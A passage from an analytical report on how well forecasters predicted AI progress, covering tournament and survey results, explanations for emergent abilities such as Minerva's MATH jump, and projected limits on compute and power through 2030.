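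After the first round, Steinhardt thought that AI experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. He himself had considered a MATH score above 50% by 2025 too optimistic. He reversed his view after the second round, because the experts who wrote their forecasts down did better than the generalists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* still repeats his earlier impression. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also finds that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

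Steinhardt suggests two reasons for the reversal. Experts who volunteer a forecast may be better at it than those who don't, and people take more care over a written forecast with money attached than over a remark in a hallway.

He had also published his reasoning, so readers could check whether he was right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed happened. But he had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and that a new record might come from a model with less specialised mathematical training than Minerva.

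### The tournament of 2022

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks, made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, including four about what AI could do. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to each of these four results. The table lists these probabilities and the corresponding surprise in bits.

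| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

At a threshold of 10%, three of the four results surprised the superforecasters and one surprised the experts. The probabilities for the three test scores depend on how wide a range of scores counts as the result, so the table is better for comparing the two groups than for comparing questions.

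If the questions were independent, their bits would add up to 15 for the superforecasters, or odds of about 1 in 32,000, and 9 for the experts, or about 1 in 500. But the questions are closely related, because better language models would raise all four results together. If the results were perfectly correlated, the combined surprise would be no greater than that of the least expected one, the gold medal. The true figure is therefore probably between 5.4 and 15 bits for the superforecasters and between 3.5 and 9 for the experts. Even the lower figures are over the 10% threshold.

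The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50.

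Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assume either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it was more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

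This doesn't show that a simple rule would have predicted the AI results. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a first gold medal has no earlier values to extrapolate. But when a quantity has a long history, a forecaster should have a specific reason to depart from the trend.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* also compares the tournament's forecasts for two inputs to AI progress with Epoch AI's figures. The median superforecaster predicted that the most anyone would spend on computing for a single AI experiment by the end of 2024 would be $35 million, while the median expert predicted $60 million. Whether $60 million was too low depends on how costs are estimated, since estimates for Llama 3.1 405B range from about $50 million to $170 million.

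Their forecasts of growth look worse. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would rise by 6–11% a year. Starting from $35 million, growth of 11% a year would reach about $530 million in 2050. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million in July 2025. The forecast for 2050 could in principle still come true, but only if spending stopped rising almost immediately.

The efficiency question was about image recognition. The superforecasters' forecasts work out to gains of 1.2× to 1.6× a year and the experts' to 1.4× to 1.7×, whereas Hernandez and Brown had measured 1.7× a year up to 2019. Most participants therefore expected progress to slow. Some had studied the trends and concluded that they were ending. One team noted that the largest training run in 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to keep up with the trend identified in 2018, while GPT-3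 had cost only $4.6 million.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024, some forecasters had learned to expect fast progress. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results.

| Question | Value known to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
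|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
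| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Revenue here is the annual run rate.

The last column shows calibration, because well-calibrated people's 80% intervals should contain the result about 80% of the time. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, very close to that target, although only 127 to 149 people gave usable intervals for each benchmark. Calibration was worse on revenue, where more than two in five intervals did not contain the result.

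The benchmark forecasts were also much better than assuming no change. Their largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Based on some respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thinks they neglected the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract unwelcome attention. On SWE-bench, the median forecast was 7 points too high.

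The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because it combined two groups whose errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median was also accurate partly because the second group answered after this large jump had happened.

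The revenue forecast was a clearer failure, as actual revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the three companies' total was probably closer to $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4×, which would have given about $22 billion from the corrected figure and closed roughly half the gap in proportional terms. The other half remained because revenue grew about 4.8× from that higher base. Extending the trend would not have helped, because respondents who did so typically assumed growth of 2× to 3×, and even 3× gives only $19 billion. As with analysts' forecasts of capital spending, the growth rate itself had changed.

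Respondents' largest proportional error was a threefold overestimate of how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risks from its models. The median respondent put the probability of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, a surprise of only 0.7, 0.6 and 1.7 bits respectively.

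These respondents were unusual. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their results show that people who followed AI closely could predict a year of benchmark scores, but not that most AI researchers, let alone the public, would have done as well. Respondents who expected machines to overtake people after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks, but the margin could easily be chance.

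### A forecast for 2026 and its revision

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, came third in that survey. On 14 January 2026, she forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was 40 hours.

Extrapolating the trend gives different results depending on the period used. The best model at the time had a horizon of 4.9 hours. In a year, that would grow to about 16 hours if horizons kept doubling every seven months, as they had since 2019, or to about 32 hours if they doubled every 135 days, the rate for early 2025. Cotra's range included both figures.

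In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, already half the median that Cotra had forecast in January for the end of the year. The estimate was very uncertain, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If her January forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave a horizon above 100 hours a probability of about 1%, so that outcome would carry nearly 7 bits of surprise.

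Her original forecast now looks better than it did in February. In November, METR put public models at up to 27 hours on its new tasks, close to her January median and far below 100. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks changed, and the year isn't over. Still, it would have been premature in February, only a few weeks after she made the forecast, to call it wrong and count it among AI's surprises.

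One person's forecast is a small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a larger sample, from a panel that recorded forecasts of METR's time horizon in 2026.

### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest candidate for a surprise is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The trend rule would have predicted fewer than one resolution in six months.

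Ranking problems by mentions reduces the temptation to choose only dramatic cases, and the fixed list of 100 shows how many problems remain unsolved. Counts of successes alone can mislead. On 6 October, for example, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those it tried.

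Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from mathematicians, many of whom were amazed. Tim Santens, for example, had thought of one of the theorems as "complete science fiction". These reactions came after the event and contain no probabilities, so they can't be scored as forecasts.

The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, allows a better test. An Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved it in November 2026. The expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but its forecast for 2030 is more useful for judging so early a result. Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* that the panel put the chance by 2030 at 20%. The organisers collected these forecasts in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave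 2* (2025).

A solution by November 2026 is also a solution by 2030, so a consistent forecaster who gave 20% to the later date would have given at most 20% to the earlier one. The surprise was therefore at least 2.3 bits. If the 20% were spread evenly over the months to 2030, about 5% would fall before the end of November 2026, and the surprise would be about 4.3 bits. That is around the stricter threshold, but the even spread is a guess, and nobody recorded a probability for the earlier date.

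Two Metaculus questions show how much wording matters. isinlor (2020), in *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, asked whether AI would solve the next of these problems. Users put the chance at 38% in November 2025, which makes the proof a surprise of only 1.4 bits. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in mid-2026, with 26.5% on a date before 2030. This second question requires an AI that works independently and a proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof by a person working with AI doesn't meet the first condition, so the question remains open.

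### How typical the misses are

Famous misses alone would make forecasters look worse than they were, so a larger set of questions is a better test of whether they usually expected too little progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned in 2019. For each question, he found the percentile at which the result fell in the Metaculus forecast. The percentiles were consistent with an even spread, so there was no sign of overall bias.

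Errors in opposite directions offset each other in the average. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance. When forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. The result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

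Some of these questions measure AI progress poorly, either because they concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, or because they counted papers over periods so short that conference deadlines could affect the answer. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Prieto's results therefore support the claim that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but are weaker evidence that they overestimated the growth of AI computing.

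Forecasters also did not do well in absolute terms. About 30% of the forecasts scored worse than a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, and the average score was well below the usual level on Metaculus. Forecasts can be unbiased overall and still have large errors in both directions.

The well-known misses are also less independent than they seem. MATH and MMLU appear in both of Steinhardt's rounds and in the 2022 tournament, so a few advances in language models produced many of the poor forecasting scores.

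The second premise is true of language and mathematics tests in 2021 and 2022, especially for generalist forecasters. Superforecasters gave the four AI results in the tournament an average probability of 9.7%. Experts gave them 24.6%, which is low, but not low enough to make the results astonishing. The premise is not true of AI as a whole, since progress on robust image recognition fell short of the forecasts. In 2025, the companies' revenue surprised people who followed the field closely, but benchmark scores did not. In 2026, the speed of progress in mathematics probably surprised even the experts, by roughly 2 to 4 bits or more for the Riemann hypothesis.

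## Explaining why steady inputs gave unexpected abilities

The third premise is that growth in the inputs explains why forecasts of AI's abilities fell short. The misses have four plausible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Hidden progress: average error falls smoothly, but single abilities appear abruptly | A finer measure was rising before the test score moved |
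| Misjudged inputs: forecasters expected compute or spending to slow | Recorded input forecasts were too low, and correcting them would have raised the ability forecast enough |
| New methods: developers got more from the same compute | Models with similar compute differ greatly depending on the method |
| Misjudged difficulty: the task was easier for machines than people thought | Someone recorded what the task would take, and a developer then succeeded with far less |

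Two results serve as test cases. In 2022, Minerva scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, against a forecast of 12.7%. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

Many other abilities have appeared suddenly, as GPT-3's three-digit addition did. Ganguli and colleagues also describe Gopher's results on MMLU, where every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

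Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the scores of the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
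| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Doing better on maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In the last example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and a model that read text in both directions might do better. But Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. The thresholds are not fixed, however. Wei and colleagues note that a model trained on better data may acquire an ability with less compute.

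### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every step is right. The model then succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting the whole task right |
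|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 points to the score, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds another 49. The early progress is also easy to miss, because a model with p = 0.5 would score zero on a test of 100 such tasks about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used GPT-3 models doing arithmetic to test whether the way abilities are measured can make them seem to appear suddenly. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined the emergent abilities others reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

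The same arithmetic makes the jump in three-digit addition look less sudden, though still large. If an answer needs three correct digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their scores with their loss. Scores improved from the start on eight of twelve tests, but on the other four, including MMLU and the school maths problems in GSM8K, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the researchers also measured the probability models gave the right answer, which is not all-or-nothing, and found the same threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only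 to their data and way of splitting text into tokens.

Chance also contributes to sudden jumps in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. When the models were tested on longer additions than they had trained on, their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. A jump between two model sizes can therefore partly reflect a lucky training run. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

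For a forecaster, whether a jump is "real" matters less than whether anyone had published a measure that predicted it. Wei and colleagues had already seen loss improve on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise.

Unnoticed progress in larger models explains only part of the jump in MATH scores from the old record of 6.9% to Minerva's 50.3%. If a typical problem takes ten steps, that jump requires raising p, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.77 to 0.93, so all-or-nothing scoring did magnify the gain. But PaLM, the general model from which Google built Minerva, scored only 8.8%, which implies p = 0.78. Almost all of the improvement came after PaLM, with hardly any extra training compute.

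An olympiad medal also depends on a threshold. Suppose gold requires at least five correct solutions out of six, and a system solves each problem independently with probability q. Its chance of gold is 6q⁵(1 − q) + q⁶, which rises from 11% at q = 0.5 to 66% at q = 0.8. A moderate error in forecasting the system's ability could therefore lead to a large error in forecasting the medal. Showing that this happened would require a record of how q changed between 2022 and 2025, based on proofs marked to the olympiad's standard.

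### Misjudged inputs

Underestimated inputs cannot explain why the MATH forecast was too low. PaLM appeared roughly two years after GPT-3 and used about eight times as much training compute. That is growth of just under 3× a year, slower than the 5× trend for language models. PaLM also scored below the forecast of 12.7% until Google changed the method. A forecaster who had known only PaLM's size in advance would have had no reason to predict 50%.

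The case is stronger for the olympiad, because the people who gave a gold medal a low probability also forecast spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the 2022 tournament's answers with the assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI might transform the economy. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every 2.5 years. The superforecasters expected only $35 million by the end of 2024 and slow growth after that. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives a best guess of $650 million for 2025 and predicts that both forecasts will be wrong, the tournament's by much more.

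Both sets of growth rates now look low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. In defense of the tournament's participants, Hadshar points out that they stopped forecasting in October 2022, when it was unclear how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4.

Correcting the error would not have changed the olympiad forecast much, though. A generous correction replaces $35 million with the $490 million that Grok 4 cost in July 2025:

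1. The ratio is 490 / 35 = 14. Assume that 14 times the money buys 14 times the compute.
2. On the combined benchmark score used earlier, ability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so the extra compute adds 0.168 × ln 14 ≈ 0.44.
3. The most capable models improved by 0.55 a year, so 0.44 is worth about ten months.

Moving a forecast forward by ten months seems unlikely to turn 2.3% into an even chance. The calculation is rough because the score covers many skills besides mathematics. The calculation also counts only the direct effect of a larger training run. Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, so larger budgets may have helped them find the methods they later used to win the gold. If so, growth in spending caused part of the surprise indirectly, and a forecaster would have needed to predict the results of those experiments.

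### What new methods added

The causes of the MATH result are unusually easy to separate, because Google tested the old and new methods at three model sizes. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Minerva was built. The researchers further trained finished PaLM models on scientific papers and on web pages with the mathematical notation left intact. They prompted each model to write out its steps, had it solve each problem many times, and kept the most common answer, a technique called majority voting.

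| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Even the smallest Minerva, about a sixtieth the size of the largest, beat the 12.7% forecast without voting. The further training for the largest model took 6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (2.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, only 3% of the compute used to train PaLM. Voting required no training, but the model had to generate 64 solutions to each problem.

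Scale still made a large difference once the methods were in place. From the smallest PaLM to the largest Minerva with voting, the score rose by 48.8 points:

- Size alone gave 7.3 points (1.5% to 8.8%).
- The new methods alone gave 23.9 points (1.5% to 25.4%).
- The remaining 17.6 points appeared only when Google combined the two.

That last share depends on the unit. In log-odds, model size alone adds 1.8 and the methods alone add 3.1. Their sum exceeds the total gain of 4.2, so combining them gives no extra benefit. The methods contribute more than size in either unit. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of size, because Google trained the largest Minerva on only 26 billion additional tokens and the smallest on 164 billion.

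Some of the methods also depended on models having already grown larger. LaMDA models did better by writing out the steps than by answering directly only at around 10²³ FLOP of training compute. But the smallest Minerva model did well with written steps, which suggests that suitable training data can partly make up for smaller size.

No comparable table exists for the systems that reached olympiad gold in 2025, so the attribution rests on indirect evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more computation before they answer brought especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5, despite using less training compute, supports the same explanation, as does the faster rise in benchmark scores after reasoning models appeared.

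Studies of many models also show that methods matter more in mathematics than in most other subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from thousands of openly available models to estimate a ceiling for each level of pre-training compute, set at the score that only 2% of models with that much compute exceed. On four of six tests, the ceiling estimated from one period's models also fitted the next period's. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising at fixed compute. Models with only pre-training scored close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it in mathematics.

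Zhang and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could score at most 54% on the hardest problems in MATH. PaLM, trained with two and a half times that compute, had scored 8.8% on problems of all levels. Some of the improvement may come from newer models having been trained on the questions, which have been public since 2021.

Mertens and colleagues reach a similar result for the same hard problems. Over their two and a half years of data, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as an 11-fold increase in compute in mathematics and a 7.5-fold increase on MMLU-Pro. They still attribute about three-quarters of the best models' mathematics performance to compute. Their data exclude reasoning models, so the researchers can't tell how much scale contributed to the olympiad gold.

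New methods are probably the largest cause of both surprises, though the evidence is much better for MATH than for the olympiad. The third premise, as stated, is therefore too simple. Growth in compute produced models that the new methods could improve, but even forecasters who had known exactly how fast compute would grow would have missed most of the gain.

### Misjudged difficulty

MATH's creators recorded how hard they thought it was. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), they estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if the trend in model size continued. Their GPT-2 results roughly reproduce the estimate:

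1. A model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. That is 1.5 points for a 15-fold increase, or about 1.3 points for each factor of ten.
2. Going from 6.9% to 40% takes 33 more points, or about 26 factors of ten.
3. Multiplying 1.5 × 10⁹ by 10²⁶ gives about 10³⁵.

Fifteen months later, a model with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters scored 50.3%. The extrapolation was a good forecast of what size alone would do, even though it was far off for this model. It gives about 10% for a model as large as PaLM, which scored 8.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues had also correctly concluded that large gains would require new methods.

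People misjudged how hard those methods would be to find. More mathematical text, written steps and voting are simple ideas. Written steps had even seemed unpromising, because Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models of 2021 did worse when they wrote a solution before answering. Part of the surprise on MATH also came from a delay in measurement, since existing models were better than the published record suggested. When Google's team ran the same test on a model that OpenAI had already released, it scored 19.1%, nearly three times the record of 6.9%.

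Human scores may have contributed to the mistake. People and machines find different things hard, and a machine can train on more worked mathematics than any student could read. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to each of several university students. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist got 90%. When educated people fail most of the questions on a test, it looks far beyond a system that scores 7%.

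For the olympiad, this explanation is hard to separate from the others. A probability of 2.3% doesn't show whether a forecaster thought the problems were too hard for machines, expected investment to slow or did not foresee reasoning models. In the tournament, the same superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the scores that models later achieved on MATH and MMLU, which suggests that they underestimated language models in general, not just on olympiad problems.

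Hard tasks do not always need a new method. After GPT-3 failed the word-meaning test, researchers expected to need a different design, but more compute was enough, which was not the case on MATH. Smaller models scored close to the floor on both tests, so a forecaster could not have told from the scores alone whether more compute would be enough.

### Whether prediction has improved

Some multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from scale because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, after studying five families of models on twelve tests. The probability of the right answer usually rises with compute, but the probabilities of the wrong answers change too. If the right answer rises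 from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong one rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the model now fails the question even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before.

For about 90% of a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75). Once the researchers compared the right answer with the alternatives, only 40% of the questions showed a correlation that strong. Switching to a continuous score did not restore it. This qualifies the 2023 argument for using continuous scores to reveal smooth progress.

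The best recent evidence of improvement comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend, so the team made the tests easier by giving the models help:

1. Give each small model varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution.
2. Fit one S-shaped curve that relates the score to both the model's scale and the amount of help.
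3. Read off the curve's prediction for a large model with no help.

Showing a model part of a solution and training it with more compute have similar effects on its score. In one family of models, scores on GSM8K stayed near zero up to about 10²² FLOP of training compute. When the models were shown a solution with half its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%.

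Van Adrichem and colleagues made their most precise forecast by blending each small model's predictions with those of a stronger model that could see the solution. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge.

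These are backtests on existing models, and all the models in a family shared a similar recipe. Lourie and colleagues warn that a predictable trend in one set-up may vanish in another, so a developer has to check it again after changing the data or the task. The method also needs a worked solution or a stronger model, and neither is available for an unsolved problem in mathematics.

Prediction has therefore improved most for developers who enlarge a model without changing how it is trained. If hinting had existed in 2022, it might have helped Google predict PaLM's score of 8.8% on MATH. Google could not have used it to predict Minerva's 50.3% from PaLM's smaller versions, because they had not been through the training that raised Minerva's score. The ceilings that Zhang and colleagues estimate have the same limitation, because they reflect a new method only after models using it have exceeded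 the old ceiling.

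## Projecting the inputs and finding their limits

Forecasting AI abilities from compute requires an estimate of future compute, which usually comes from extending the past trend. The extension holds only while the world can build, power and pay for the hardware that the largest training runs need.

### A run's share of world compute

The compute used in the largest runs has grown 5× a year, and the installed capacity of AI chips perhaps 3.3×. A single run's share of world compute therefore rises about 1.5× a year (5 / 3.3). The time until it reaches a ceiling is:

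years = ln(ceiling / starting share) / ln(growth of runs / growth of capacity)

The starting share comes from Grok 4, which took an estimated 246 million H100-hours to train in a year when the world had perhaps 10 million H100-equivalents running. Those chips could supply about 88 billion hours a year, so Grok 4 used about 0.28% of a year's world compute. The assumed ceiling is 10%, which a developer would reach if it had a quarter of the world's chips and used 80% of them for one run lasting six months.

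| Growth of installed capacity | Yearly rise in the run's share | Share reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 1.2× | 2043 |
| 3.3× | 1.5× | 2034 |
| 2.5× | 2.0× | 2030 |

The first row uses 4.1×, the top of the 2.7× to 4.1× interval that Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives for the 3.3× figure. The last row uses the recent growth rate of chip sales. If that rate persists, the growth of installed capacity will gradually approach it, so 2030 is the best of the three dates.

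A developer's total compute has less room to grow than the compute used for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, across research, training and serving customers. If OpenAI's total grew 5× a year and the world's grew 3.3×, OpenAI would use half of the world's AI compute by late 2028 or 2029. If the world's total grew only 2.5× a year, OpenAI would reach half between autumn 2027 and spring 2028. In a slower-growth case from Epoch AI, the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4× a year while the world's total grows 3×, which brings their share to about 80% within five years.

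A developer can delay this by giving more of its compute to the final training run. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final runs in 2024. Raising that to half would allow a run five times as large on the same chips, but that is only one year of growth at the current trend.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the fullest attempt to find the physical limits. It estimates the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030.

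| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking these together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible. The largest runs would reach that size if they grew 4× a year from their 2024 level.

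The study's estimates don't show that today's trend can last until 2030, though people often cite it as evidence that it can. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would reach about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030, which is above the study's whole range for power. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then would take growth of only 3× a year.

### Electric power and building time

The study's estimate of power demand starts from Llama 3.1 405B:

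1. Training used about 16,000 H100s at 1,700 watts each, everything included, or 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger.
3. By 2030, chips should be 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic should save another factor of 2, and runs should last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24.
4. The run therefore needs about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

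Epoch AI projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to other uses and 30 GW left for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one training run.

So far, the build-out has been faster than the study assumed. The study's path implies about 6.5 GW of AI capacity in the US at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips sold worldwide by then would draw over 10 GW, not counting servers and cooling. If half of those chips were in the US, and servers and cooling roughly doubled their power draw, US capacity was closer to 10 GW. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, a level the leading company reaches in 2030 on the study's path. But that is a plan, and OpenAI had 1.9 GW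 at the end of 2025.

The study's assumption that energy efficiency would improve 1.28× a year has held up well. OpenAI's estimated computing capacity per gigawatt rose about 1.34× a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

Projected demand has risen too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1–5 GW, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected 4–16 GW. Most of the increase could come from assuming that compute grows 5× a year instead of 4×, a difference that compounds to a factor of three over five years. The 2026 edition estimates that US construction can probably support runs on the scale of 10 GW, which is below the top of its projected range.

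Developers can pay for more power, but it takes time to build. Epoch AI found that gas and solar plants take under two years to build, while new transmission lines take about ten. It expected the power infrastructure for a training run to cost around 40% as much as the chips by 2030, so a developer that could afford the chips could probably afford the power.

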